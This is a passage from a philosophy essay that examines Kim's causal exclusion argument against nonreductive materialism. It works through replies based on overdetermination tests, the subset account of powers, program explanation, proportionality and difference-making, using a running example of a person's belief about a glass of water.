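Kim could divide N into two properties, one for each kind of chemistry, as he divided pain into human pain and Martian pain. Block replies that saving the exclusion argument is not enough to justify this division, since we could avoid the same problems by accepting that properties at many levels have effects without competing. Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, defends Kim by arguing that levels are only ways of describing a single reality, so each level does not have its own causal laws. But this does not explain why a single description, "rigid", fits things with different structures and still predicts how they will move.

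Kim's distinction answers the worry that only particles cause anything. It helps much less with properties that differently built things share, and believing that the glass holds water may be one of these. A reductionist can consistently say about rigidity, and even about N, what Kim says about belief, but then it no longer seems safe to stop the reduction at the neural level.

### A hidden premise about events

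Kim uses the same letters for properties and for their instances. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, show that this shorthand hides a gap in his argument. Let m be Mara's having the belief on this occasion, and n her having N. Suppose m and n both cause n*, the instance of N*, and n* is not overdetermined. By the exclusion principle, n* has only one sufficient cause, so m and n must be the same event. But M and N can still be different properties of that event. So far the argument supports Davidson's conclusion that mental events are physical events, without relying on his claim that causes require strict laws.

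To reach his own conclusion from there, Kim needs his theory of events, which counts m and n as two events because M and N are different properties. But on this theory, anyone who says that every mental event is a physical event must also identify the mental properties involved with physical ones. Davidson and Fodor accepted the first claim and denied the second. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that this hidden premise begs the question, because it rules out the classic form of nonreductive materialism from the start.

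They also doubt that Kim's theory of events is compatible with the exclusion principle. Brutus killed Caesar, and in doing so murdered him. Killing and murdering are different properties, so on Kim's theory there were two events, and both caused Calpurnia to grieve. But her grief was not overdetermined, since the murder could not have happened without the killing. Kim could reply that only some properties give rise to events of their own. He would then have to say which ones do, and he once suggested that mental properties might not.

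In a footnote, Kim proposes restating the argument in terms of what a cause does in virtue of a property. He would then need an exclusion principle for properties. If the principle says that a cause never has an effect in virtue of two distinct properties, Brutus's act could not have grieved Calpurnia both as a killing and as a murder. If it covers only independent properties, it does not apply to M and N, because N guarantees M.

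Kim's argument, as he wrote it, does seem to beg the question. But if m and n are one event, Mara's belief may still be a cause only in the way that the soprano's plea was, with its meaning having no effect. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) states the problem without relying on any theory of events. In this version, once some properties completely explain what caused an event, no other properties can figure in a causal explanation of it. We still need a reason to believe this principle.

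Corry thinks that even the version based on completeness begs the question against some opponents. Emergentists hold that complex things can have causal powers that do not come from their parts. An emergentist could say that M is a physical property and is itself the physical cause that completeness requires. To block this reply, Kim would have to take completeness to mean that every physical event with a cause has one traceable to the properties of individual particles, which emergentists deny. This objection matters less to most nonreductive materialists, who agree with Kim that wholes get their powers from their parts.

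### Are irreducible mental causes superfluous?

Kim once called the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth". Morris (2023), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, thinks it is not true as it stands. He borrows a counterexample from Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane, in which a hammer lying on soft clay leaves a dent where its head rests. Both the hammer and its head cause the dent, but this is not overdetermination of the kind that occurs when two marksmen fire at once. Árnadóttir and Crane conclude that there is no exclusion problem.

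Morris thinks the problem survives as one about simplicity. When two marksmen hit the same victim, each shot also has effects of its own, such as a separate noise. But if beliefs were irreducible, physical causes would already be enough for every effect that any belief ever had. Morris sees this as a violation of Ockham's razor, the maxim that we should not posit more things than we need. His objection is that irreducible causes are unnecessary, not that they are impossible, so it does not help to reply that they are closely tied to physical ones.

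This seems a better foundation for the argument, though a more modest one. Morris allows that philosophers disagree about how much force the razor has here, given that the physical facts guarantee the mental ones. Once we have placed the dots on a grid, we don't have to add the symmetry. We also have good reason, from what Mara says and does, to think that she has the belief, so we aren't positing it to fill a gap in her neurology. Simplicity therefore gives us little reason to conclude that her belief is idle. At most, it favours identifying the belief with N, much as Smart argued for sensations. We would then have to weigh that gain in simplicity against the possible loss of a single property that Mara, her brother and a Martian share when they all believe the glass holds water.

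### Reducing content or losing its effects

In *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, Mendola (2022) summarizes the exclusion argument's conclusion as the claim that mental properties have effects only if they are identical with physical ones. So even if the argument succeeds, a person's beliefs may still affect what they do. A materialist who accepts the conclusion must either reduce mental content to physical properties or deny that it has any effects.

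If we denied its effects, we would lose more than the ordinary explanation of Mara's reach. By the first stage of the argument, her belief would not cause her intention either, and no belief would lead to another because of its content. If she saw her brother fill the glass at the tap and concluded that it held water, we would have to say that the content of what she saw did not help cause her conclusion. Kim points out that perception, memory and reasoning all involve mental causation, so we would lose human knowledge as well as human action.

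Kim therefore chooses reduction for beliefs and desires. But even if content is physical, that does not guarantee that it has effects. If Mara's belief is a physical property that includes her past dealings with water as well as the state of her brain, her brain state alone still seems enough, in the circumstances, to make her reach. Those past dealings would then seem as superfluous as M did beside N, even though they are entirely physical.

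## Replies that share causal powers between mental and physical properties

A popular reply to the exclusion argument is that Mara's belief and its realizer N both move her arm without competing, because the belief is nothing over and above the physical facts. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, illustrates this reply with an example like the following. If Mara and her brother pay a bridge toll with one five-dollar bill from a piggy bank they share, both have paid, but the collector has only five dollars.

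Anyone who says this rejects the exclusion principle, a position Bennett calls compatibilism. She thinks it is not enough to assert that closely related causes don't compete. A nonreductive materialist who says that the belief and N are distinct but too closely related to compete also needs to explain why being closely related keeps them from competing.

### A test for overdetermination

Bennett's own account began with *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003). She proposes that two causes, m and p, overdetermine an effect e only if both of these conditionals are true, and not just vacuously true:

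- O1: Had m occurred but not p, e would have occurred anyway.
- O2: Had p occurred but not m, e would have occurred anyway.

A conditional is vacuously true when its first half describes something impossible. On the usual theory, "If there had been a round square on the table, the glass would have fallen over" counts as true, but only because there is no possible situation in which it could turn out false. The test sorts familiar cases as follows:

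| Relation between m and p | Example | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermining causes | Two marksmen each fire a fatal shot | True | True |
| Joint causes | Two people lift a piano that neither could lift alone | False | False |
| Only m is a cause | Heat (m) and smoke (p) from a fire that melts wax | True | False |
| One event under two descriptions | The stabbing of Caesar and the stabbing of Calpurnia's husband | Vacuous | Vacuous |

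Let m be Mara's belief that the glass holds water, p the physical event that realizes it, and e the rising of her arm. Bennett thinks the status of O1 is complicated for a materialist and relies on O2. Would Mara's arm still have risen if p had happened without the belief?

The answer depends on how much we include in p. If p is everything physical that fixes what Mara believes, including any relevant facts outside her brain, a materialist thinks that p could not occur without the belief, so O2 is vacuous. If p is only a pattern of firing in some of her neurons, it could occur without the belief, for example if the neurons were in a dish. But they would not then raise her arm, so O2 is false. Either way, Mara's case differs from the firing squad, where each marksman would have killed the victim if the other had not fired.

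Martin Jones objected that some firing squads fail the test too. Billy doesn't want to be the only one to shoot the victim, so he waits until Suzy has fired. Their bullets strike together, but if Billy had fired and Suzy had not, the victim would have lived, because Billy would have fired into the air. Bennett answers that the relevant event is Billy's firing at the victim, or else that some later pair of events, such as the flights of the two bullets, overdetermines the death.

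A similar answer seems to work against a case in Bernstein's *Overdetermination Underdetermined*. An alarm sounds if it detects either the chemical dichromate or anything orange. Dichromate is necessarily orange, so it could not be present without something orange, and one of the conditionals is vacuous. Yet the chemical and the colour both seem sufficient to set off the alarm. But if the alarm has one sensor for chemicals and another for colours, either sensor could have sent its signal without the other, and the two signals overdetermine the noise. Nobody expects Mara's belief and N to send separate signals to her shoulder in this way.

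A more serious difficulty is that Bennett assumes N needs the same surroundings to be a belief as it needs to raise an arm, which may be false. If an injury cut N off from the parts of Mara's brain that handle speech and reasoning but left its route to her arm intact, N might no longer be a belief about water, yet together with her thirst it would still send her hand towards the glass. O2 would then be true. Bennett could make O2 vacuous again by including the connections to speech and reasoning in p, but those connections sent nothing to the arm, and a smaller physical cause was already enough. Since the test states only a necessary condition for overdetermination, this would not prove that the reach is overdetermined, but it would remove Bennett's reason for denying it. The same difficulty arises if N needs a history of dealings with water to be about water.

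### Why dualists cannot borrow this reply

A property dualist can also say that Mara's belief and N are closely connected, since laws of nature link them. Bennett argues that laws don't connect them closely enough. The dualist thinks N could have occurred without the belief, whatever other physical conditions we add to N, so O2 is never vacuous.

To find out whether O2 is false, we have to imagine the situation most like the actual one in which N occurs without the belief. According to David Lewis's influential account of such comparisons, a small, local breach of law departs less from reality than a large change in what happens. For the dualist, then, the closest situation is one in which everything physical stays the same and the law linking N with the belief lapses for a moment. N still sends its signals and Mara's arm still rises, so O2 is true. A dualist who thinks the belief is sufficient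 for the reach will also find it hard to deny O1, so the case passes the test, as the firing squad does. A materialist avoids this result because he thinks the situation the dualist describes is impossible.

The blog post *Bennett on Non-Reductive Physicalism* objects that a dualist such as David Chalmers can also appeal to the dish. Chalmers thinks it is a law that whatever functions as a normal brain does has the same conscious life. Putting the neurons in a dish breaks no law, so he could say that this possibility is closer to actuality than one in which a law is broken. On Lewis's standard this is wrong, because moving the neurons to a dish changes a great many facts. A dualist could reject the standard, but Bennett warns that doing so has consequences elsewhere. If we preferred changing the facts to breaking a law, we would have to say that the air pressure would have been different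 if the barometer had not fallen, and the storm would then seem to depend on the barometer.

Some philosophers suggest that the exclusion principle is plausible only if we think of causes as transmitting force, and that it fails if causation is just one event's depending on another. Bennett replies that firing squads overdetermine deaths whatever causation is, so any good theory has to distinguish a death caused by two bullets from an arm's rising because of a belief and its realizer. She thinks that only the relation between the causes can distinguish the two cases.

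### A belief's powers as some of its realizer's powers

Bennett's test doesn't explain why O2 has its status. Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson offer an explanation, called the subset account, on which the belief and N share causal powers the way Mara and her brother shared the five-dollar bill.

Shoemaker individuates properties by the powers they give to the things that have them. Most of these powers are conditional. Being knife-shaped gives a thing the power to cut butter if it is also made of wood, and to cut wood if it is also made of steel. Similarly, believing that the glass holds water gives Mara the power to reach for it if she also wants a drink. Pineda and Vicente, in *Shoemaker’s analysis of realization*, quote his 2001 definition, on which property X realizes property Y just in case the conditional powers that Y bestows are a subset of those that X bestows, and X is not a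 conjunction that includes Y. The last clause prevents the conjunctive property of being tall and believing that the glass holds water from counting as a realizer of the belief.

Let M be the property of having Mara's belief, N its realizer in her, and K its realizer in a Martian. Suppose these properties bestow only the following powers:

| Power | M | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| r: with a desire to drink, to cause a reach for the glass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
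| s: with a desire to answer "What's in the glass?", to cause the answer "Water" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w: with a desire to save a wilting plant, to cause pouring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g: to use up glucose in a patch of cortex | No | Yes | No |
| v: to make an electrode in the cortex register a pulse | No | Yes | No |
| b: to drain a Martian's battery | No | No | Yes |

So M = {r, s, w}, N = {r, s, w, g, v} and K = {r, s, w, b}. M is a proper subset of both N and K, so it is not identical to either. When Mara reaches for the glass, she exercises the power r, which belongs to both M and N. Because r is exercised only once, her reaching is not caused twice. The account also gives Mara and the Martian a shared property made up of powers, whereas Lewis held that the property all believers share causes nothing.

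M and N must have the very same powers, not just matching ones. Bennett imagines two children who stand five feet apart and throw indistinguishable rocks at a window. Almost every power of one throw has an exact counterpart in the other, and the breaking is still overdetermined. To avoid overdetermination, the r that belongs to Mara's belief must be numerically identical to the r that belongs to N, much as there was only one five-dollar bill. This requires that we can count powers and tell them apart, which is a substantial metaphysical commitment. Wilson says that her talk of powers is only shorthand for the causal contributions a property makes. Bennett doubts that shorthand can support the claim that M and N literally share something, though she presents this as a drawback to weigh, not a refutation.

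N sends a particular pattern of pulses down human nerves, while K might send a current to a tentacle, so it is unclear whether they share one power, r, or have two powers that we describe the same way, as "causing a reach." John Heil has long argued that a single predicate can apply to many things because they are similar, even if no one property is exactly the same in all of them. If he is right about beliefs, N and K may have similar powers but none in common. M would then be an empty set, and the account would have shown only that we use the same word for Mara and the Martian.

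### Does the belief do anything of its own?

Gualtiero Piccinini asked Jaegwon Kim by email whether the subset view escapes his argument, and published the reply in *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*. Kim thought the view was "an attempt to solve a substantive philosophical problem by definitions." On the subset definition, N realizes Mara's belief only if the belief has some of N's power to cause physical events, but whether beliefs have any such power is the question in dispute.

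This is fair if the account is meant to prove that beliefs have effects. Alex Skiles, commenting on the exchange, replied that Shoemaker and Wilson aim only to show that if beliefs have physical effects, those effects need not be overdetermined. Bennett also thinks that an answer to the exclusion argument requires only this. She adds that anyone who doubts that beliefs have effects will deny that beliefs have any causal powers.

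Brian McLaughlin asked in 2007 why mental causation would not be redundant on this view, since N has r whether or not we count M as a further property. Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives had argued in 2005 that we should posit only as many properties as we need to account for a thing's powers. By that standard, N is enough. In *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, Schroer points out a gap in the charge of redundancy. M and N both include the power to cause a reach, but it does not follow that both cause the reach when it happens. Shoemaker thinks that only the property whose powers best fit the effect causes it. Schroer notes that Shoemaker gives little argument for this beyond intuitive examples, and McLaughlin suspects that it is a rule about good explanations, not about causes.

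Shoemaker used an analogy to argue that parts and wholes do not compete as causes. A firing squad shoots a salvo at Smith, and only Jones's shot hits him. We can say that both the salvo and Jones's shot killed Smith without implying that he was killed twice. If M's powers are part of N's, then M stands to N as Jones's shot stands to the salvo. But Kevin Morris and Paul Audi noticed that the analogy has an awkward consequence. The salvo killed Smith because Jones's shot did, and there would have been no salvo without the individual shots. By analogy, N moves Mara's arm because her belief does, and N depends on the belief. This gives the belief a causal role, but materialists hold that the belief depends on N.

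Pineda and Vicente develop the point by arguing that the subset relation does not explain why r, s and w could not occur alone, in a creature with no further powers and so no physical realizer. A materialist can add a principle that these powers never occur alone. But then the view is materialist only because of that principle, and the account of realization does not explain why the principle is true.

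Audi also argued in 2012 that the exclusion problem returns in a new form. If N is prior to M, and properties confer powers on the things that have them, then N already confers r on Mara, and M seems to have nothing left to confer. Shoemaker might answer that properties consist of powers rather than confer them. But then N consists partly of the powers that make up M, which brings back the worry that the physical property depends on the mental one.

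The account has also had trouble with the causes of beliefs. In 2007 Shoemaker proposed that a property's identity depends partly on what can cause it. Mara's belief has a larger set of possible causes than N, since the belief might also arise from radio pulses striking a Martian's sensors. McLaughlin objected in 2009 that having the smaller set does not guarantee having the larger, so N would no longer guarantee the belief. Shoemaker then went back to individuating properties by their effects alone.

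That retreat may protect the tie between N and the belief, but it leaves out a state's causes, which seemed to matter for content. On Lewis's account, a state is the belief that a glass holds water partly because it typically results from seeing someone fill the glass from a tap. Pineda and Vicente complain that a theory mentioning only effects gives a distorted picture of mental properties. If two states led to the same behaviour but one came from dealings with water and the other from dealings with something else, the subset account could not count them as different beliefs.

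### Constitution and grounding

Derk Pereboom prefers to compare a belief and its realizer with a statue and the clay that constitutes it. Squashing the statue destroys it but not the clay, so many philosophers think the statue and the clay are two things made of the same matter. Pereboom says that N's powers constitute the powers of Mara's belief, not that they are the same powers, so he doesn't need to count one power as belonging to both N and the belief.

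Alyssa Ney argued in 2007 that an appeal to constitution does not solve the exclusion problem, and Bernstein reaches a similar conclusion. A statue that falls on someone's foot hurts because of its weight, and its weight is the weight of the clay. The properties that distinguish the statue from the clay, such as being unable to survive squashing, have no effect on the foot. If beliefs are like this, whatever distinguishes the belief from N may also have no effect. Tiehen avoids the difficulty by holding that constitution is identity. On this view, the statue and the clay can be one thing even though we say that only the clay could survive squashing, because what we count as surviving depends on whether we think of the object as clay or as a statue.

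Other materialists describe the tie as grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as a party is going on in virtue of people's talking and dancing. Thomasson gives an earlier version of this reply in *A Nonreductivist Solution to Mental Causation*. She distinguishes causation from determination and argues that explanations of the two kinds do not compete. So we can explain why Mara has her belief both by what she saw a moment ago, which caused it, and by N, which determines it. This supports Block's point that a mental state can have both an earlier cause and a present physical base. But it does not by itself settle the question about the reach, since the belief and N are both supposed to cause the reach, and so the defender of grounding still needs something like Bennett's test there.

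### Ensuring a cause without being one

All these replies try to keep the belief among the efficacious causes of the reach. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit abandon that aim in *Program Explanation* (1990), where they reject the assumption that a property can be causally relevant to an effect only by helping to produce it.

One of their examples is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. The flask cracked because a molecule had enough momentum to break a bond in the glass. But the temperature of the water ensured that some molecule would have enough momentum, and if that one had missed, another would have cracked the flask. Jackson and Pettit compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that suitable electrical events occur in a machine although only those events drive it. Similarly, Mara's belief that the glass holds water ensures that she is in some neural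 state that, given her thirst, will move her hand to the glass, and N is the state that moves it.

An explanation of this kind contains information that a description of N lacks, namely that Mara would have reached even if her belief had had another realizer. Kim replies that a property which only provides information about the real causes is still epiphenomenal. The belief is more closely tied to its realizer than smoke is to a fire, because smoke can remain after the fire is out, whereas Mara cannot have the belief without a realizer. But Jackson and Pettit accept that the belief is relevant without being efficacious.

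It is doubtful that a property is even causally relevant just because it ensures that a cause is present. Being a sleeping pill ensures that a pill contains some chemical that causes sleep, yet "It made her sleep because it was a sleeping pill" explains very little. Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that the framework works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. On Kim's distinction between levels and orders, the temperature of the water is a higher-level property, but a functional property is only a higher-order one. If believing that the glass holds water is the property of being in some state that plays a certain role, then it is also only a higher-order property, and on Bliss and Fernandez's view the framework would not work for it.

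Program explanation has one advantage in accounting for content. Bennett needs the physical cause to guarantee the belief, while Jackson and Pettit need only the reverse, that the belief guarantees some suitable physical cause. So even if Mara's belief includes her past dealings with water, and nothing in her brain guarantees those, her having the belief can still ensure that something in her brain will move her arm. But her having the belief on a Tuesday can ensure this too, and the day of the week adds nothing to the explanation. We have not yet found a reason to think that her past dealings with water add any more.

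An economist who wants to know why traders sold may be satisfied to learn that their expectations ensured that something caused them to sell. This kind of explanation is less satisfactory in the case of Mara's brother's drink. We blame her if she knew the glass was his because we suppose that this knowledge guided her hand, or at least failed to stop it, and not just that it ensured she was in some state that did.

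### Reduction in all but name?

Bernstein thinks these replies succeed only by giving up what made nonreductive materialism worth defending. If two rocks hit a window, we can say what the second one added, since the glass broke with more force, but nobody can say what Mara's belief adds to N. If the belief added a force of its own, the view would resemble dualism, and if its powers are just N's, its being mental is not the source of anything it does. Bernstein calls the subset account "a closet reduction" for this reason. She proposes that we find out what a belief contributes by considering what it would do without any realizer, even if this is impossible. We sometimes reason sensibly about the impossible, as when we agree that a mathematician would be better off if she had proved that 2 + 2 = 5.

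But it isn't clear that a contribution has to be separable to be real. A knife cuts because it is sharp, and its sharpness consists in the shape of its edge. There is no good answer to what the sharpness would cut without that shape, but we don't conclude that sharpness is useless. Bernstein's demand seems to require belief to have powers that the physical facts don't supply, which, as Bennett says, no materialist should want.

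Kim told Piccinini, who was content to call all the powers physical, that he also regards the subset view as a form of reductionism. To reduce the belief, it would be enough to identify M with some physical property, not necessarily N or K, and a property made up entirely of physical powers looks like a good candidate. Kim's 2005 remark that metaphysically necessary supervenience is "essentially a reductionist view" goes further. If he is right, Bennett has defended a position he would have counted as reductive rather than the one he was attacking. She agrees with him that those who connect mind and brain only by natural law are in trouble.

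Necessity alone doesn't seem enough for reduction, though. Andrew Melnyk and Frank Jackson think a dualist could accept that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones. Bennett doubts this is coherent, but says such a dualist could use her reply too. If the position is even possible, Kim needs more than necessary supervenience to show that a view is reductive.

Bennett suspects that the difference between reductive and nonreductive materialism is not very deep. A version of her paper quoted in *Bennett on Non-Reductive Physicalism* distinguishes narrowly physical properties from broadly physical ones. Narrowly physical properties appear in the laws of a plainly physical science such as neuroscience, and broadly physical properties can be built from them with operations such as "and", "or" and "some". For example, being in some neural or electronic state that plays a certain role is broadly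 physical. In these terms, a nonreductive materialist denies only that beliefs are narrowly physical, and many reductionists would agree.

Whatever we call these positions, they differ on whether the property common to all believers causes anything. Lewis held that only particular neural states do the causing, while Shoemaker and Wilson hold that the common property has effects too. If they are right, Mara and the Martian reach for their glasses because of something they share. Whether they are right depends on whether N and K give Mara and the Martian the same power to reach, or only two powers with the same name.

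## Replies that treat causes as difference-makers

Shoemaker and Wilson's reply to the exclusion argument depends on how we count powers. Other philosophers avoid counting powers by starting from a theory of causation and asking what would have happened if Mara's belief, or the brain state that realizes it, had been different.

### Production and dependence

Theories of causation fall roughly into two families. On production theories, a cause brings about its effect through a continuous physical process, as when one billiard ball pushes another. On dependence theories, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. An effect can depend on something that did not produce it in this physical sense. If a plant dies because a gardener forgot to water it, its death depends on the gardener's forgetting, although no energy passed from the gardener to the plant.

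*Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (Raatikainen 2018) traces how Kim changed his account of the kind of causation his exclusion argument needs. In 1993, Kim took a cause to be a condition that is sufficient for its effect under a causal law. He later claimed that the argument works whether causation is lawful sufficiency, dependence or production. But when Loewer objected that the argument relies on production, Kim agreed and added that human agency requires production too. He favoured Phil Dowe's theory, on which a causal process carries a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum.

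Raatikainen thinks this leaves Kim with a dilemma, because Dowe himself remarked that psychology contains nothing like a conservation law. If Dowe's theory covers all causation, beliefs must reduce to physics to be causes, so the exclusion argument assumes the reductionism it is supposed to establish. If the theory covers only fundamental physics, Kim cannot use it to decide whether beliefs are causes. The theory also faces a problem within physics. In an example from Christopher Hitchcock, a cue passes both momentum and a dot of blue chalk to a billiard ball. Only the momentum affects where the ball goes, and the natural way to show this is to ask where the ball would have gone without the chalk, which is a question about dependence.

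*Kim's dilemma* argues that mental causation need not be productive. It appeals to double prevention, in which a cause removes something that was preventing the effect. Muscles seem to work this way. A nerve signal releases calcium inside the muscle, and the calcium shifts a protein that was stopping the muscle's filaments from gripping one another. The filaments then pull with energy already stored in the muscle. If agency required energy to flow from the brain into the movement, people could not move their arms on purpose.

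So Kim's demand for production looks too strong. But Raatikainen agrees with Bennett that a dependence theory does not by itself answer the exclusion argument. He blames the phrase "sufficient cause". A man's taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but does not cause it. If we read the argument as only about sufficient conditions, the exclusion principle fails, as Corry's example of the electrons showed. If we read it as about difference-makers, we have to find out whether Mara's belief and its realizer each make a difference to her reach.

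### The pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo's best-known example, from 1992, is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It is shown a crimson patch and pecks. The patch's crimson color was sufficient for the peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its redness was irrelevant. If anything, redness is the better candidate for the cause, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet patch.

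Red is a determinable, and crimson and scarlet are two of its determinates, or specific ways of being red. The distinction is relative because red is itself a determinate of colour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains. Yablo proposed that mental properties are related to their physical realizers as red is to crimson. If so, Mara's belief and its realizer N do not compete to cause her reach, just as red and crimson do not compete to cause the peck.

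He then chose between them by a principle of proportionality, which says that a cause should include enough for its effect and no more than was needed. Yablo's exact version for events, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, is that c causes e only if no part of c screens c off from e, and c screens off everything that it is part of. As before, one thing screens off another when the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second.

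In the unusual sense of "part" used here, Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it, because guzzling is a more specific way of drinking. Similarly, the patch's being red is part of its being crimson. If the patch had been red without being crimson, the pigeon would still have pecked, so red screens off crimson, and crimson fails the test. Being coloured is part of being red, but red passes because the pigeon would have ignored the patch if it had been coloured without being red.

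Mara's belief also passes the test. As LePore and Loewer pointed out, her belief screens off N. The less specific belief that the glass held some liquid does not screen off her actual belief, because she would not have reached for the glass if she had believed it held vinegar.

### Are beliefs determinables?

Critics deny that a belief is related to its realizer as red is to crimson. *Crimson brain, red mind* points out that determinates of one determinable are incompatible. Nothing can be crimson and scarlet all over, but it seems possible for a creature with both neurons and circuits to have two realizers of one belief at once. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that Yablo's comparison fails both on theories that identify mental events with physical ones and on theories that treat mental states as dispositions. Crimson and scarlet also differ in colour, the respect in which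 red things are alike, whereas two realizers of Mara's belief differ in chemistry or timing and not in what she believes. A more specific version of her belief might be that the glass holds cold water from the kitchen tap.

These objections seem right, but they weaken Yablo's original comparison more than they weaken proportionality. His later principle needs only the wider relation of part to whole, in which being red is also part of being both red and round. If N guarantees the belief but the belief does not guarantee N, the belief is part of N in this sense, whether or not it is a determinable.

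Proportionality also excludes some mental causes we would want to keep. Suppose Mara believes that the glass holds cold water from the kitchen tap. She would have reached for it even if she had believed only that it held water, so the more detailed belief fails the test, although we would naturally say that it moved her. Physical causes raise the same problem. If a hammer blow breaks a window, the blow was a cause even if a slightly gentler one would have been enough. Proportionality is more plausibly a guide to choosing among causes than a condition on being one. If so, the fact that Mara's belief is more proportional than N is a reason to mention the belief, but not to deny that N moved her arm.

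The principle also faces a technical objection, which Matthew McGrath raised in 1998 and Jäger (2021) discusses in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*. Suppose the pigeon also pecks at anything with a worm on it. Being red or having a worm attached is less specific than being red, so it counts as part of being red. If the patch had been red or wormy without being red, it would have had a worm, and the pigeon would have pecked. So this disjunctive property screens off red, and red is no longer a cause. Jäger answers by ignoring badly disjunctive properties, roughly those that are much less natural than the alternatives they join. A belief may itself amount to a long disjunction of neural states, as Kim suggested, but Jäger thinks it is at least as natural as any of those states. Whether he is right depends on what the states have in common, which was also the issue in the dispute about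 jade.

### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep the idea of proportionality but do not rely on determinables. On their account, property F makes a difference to property G just in case:

1. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent, G is absent.

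They illustrate the conditions with a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. "A dose above 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, since patients who take 100 milligrams stay ill. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, since patients who take 200 milligrams also recover. "At least 150 milligrams" passes both, so it made the difference.

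Their main case comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which studies how to let paralysed people control devices by intending to move. The researchers recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for a target. A computer program used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of firing can have the same overall rate, so an intention to reach for one target can have many realizers.

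We can build a small model of this kind for Mara. Once she believes that the glass holds water, she forms an intention to reach for it. Suppose that either of two neural states, N1 or N2, could realize this intention, and that N1 actually does. In a third state, N3, she has no such intention. The last two columns show whether she reaches in each state, according to two versions of the model.

| Situation | Neural state | Does she intend to reach? | First version | Second version |
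|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | N1 | Yes | Reaches | Reaches |
| Different realizer | N2 | Yes | Reaches | Does not reach |
| No intention | N3 | No | Does not reach | Does not reach |

In the first version, Mara reaches whenever she has the intention and never reaches without it, so the intention makes the difference. She also reaches whenever she has N1, but N1 does not make the difference, because she still reaches when she has N2 instead. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, since the higher-level property excludes its own realizer as a cause.

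In the second version, only N1 leads to the reach. The intention fails the first condition, because when she has N2, she has the intention but does not reach. N1 meets both conditions, since she reaches when she has it and not otherwise. This is upwards exclusion, which Kim expected in every case.

So for List and Menzies, it is an empirical matter whether a realizer excludes a mental property or the reverse. They think the mental property usually excludes the realizer, because we expect causal claims in psychology to hold however the brain realizes the mental states. This is plausible for Mara's reaching, but less so for details such as the exact curve her hand follows. Her intention doesn't specify that curve, and the details of her neural activity may determine it.

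### How similar is similar enough?

List and Menzies state their conditions precisely using David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which "If A had been the case, B would have been" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. Lewis assumed that no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself. This would make the first condition automatically true, since Mara did intend to reach and did reach. List and Menzies therefore count some slightly different worlds as just as similar to ours as ours is to itself.

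Jäger objects that nothing determines which worlds are the most similar, although the results depend on it. In the second version of the model, if the situation with N2 counts as one of the most similar, the intention fails the first condition and only N1 makes a difference. But if we treat that situation as slightly less similar, the first condition covers only the actual situation, so the intention meets it. The intention and N1 also both meet the second condition, so both are now causes, although what N1 and N2 do hasn't changed.

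Jäger also doubts that ordinary speakers ever use conditionals in this altered sense. Suppose Anna bets Beth that if she flicks a switch, the light will come on. She flicks it, and it does. Beth cannot keep her money by pointing out that the cable was old and the light might easily have failed.

His other objection concerns the second condition. Suppose a box contains only a crimson disc and a blue one, and an experimenter shows the pigeon the crimson disc. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue and the pigeon would not have pecked. So the disc's being crimson makes a difference, as its being red does, even though crimson is more specific than the effect required. In the same way, if N1 happened to be the only state that could have realized Mara's intention at that moment, N1 would count as a cause just because no other realizer was available.

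Jäger's own account draws on Yablo's. An event x is required for y just in case, for every event z that is less specific than x and not badly disjunctive, y would not have occurred if z had occurred without x. An event x is enough for y just in case no event more specific than x is required for y. A difference-maker is both required and enough. Mara's intention and N1 therefore cannot both be difference-makers, because if the intention is enough, no more specific event is required, and N1 is more specific. On this account, Kim's exclusion principle is true of difference-makers, but it can exclude the realizer instead of the mental state. However, a difference-maker has to include every other condition the effect required, such as Mara's being able to move her arm, so the intention alone is only part of a difference-maker.

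### Does this leave physical effects without physical causes?

If Mara's intention excludes N1, her arm's rising seems to have no physical cause, which conflicts with the completeness of the physical. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that Menzies has three possible responses, none of them acceptable to a nonreductive materialist.

The first response is to give up completeness, and Menzies accepted that some physical effects have no physical difference-maker. Bermúdez and Cahen think this removes the main reason for being a materialist. The second response is to require only that each physical effect have a sufficient physical condition, and N1 is still sufficient for the reach. They reply that we must then choose whether the intention or N1 explains the reach. If the intention does, physics cannot explain every physical event. If N1 does, an explanation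 can cite something without which the effect would still have happened. The third response is to say that intentions cause actions only when the particular realizer matters, as in some readings of the second version of the model. But then no other realizer could easily have produced the same action, and multiple realization was the main reason for distinguishing the mental from the physical.

The second response seems better than Bermúdez and Cahen allow. Physiological evidence supports the claim that each movement has a sufficient physical condition, and List and Menzies do not dispute that. Raatikainen makes the same point, adding that we go wrong only if we assume that whatever is sufficient for an effect must also have made the difference to it.

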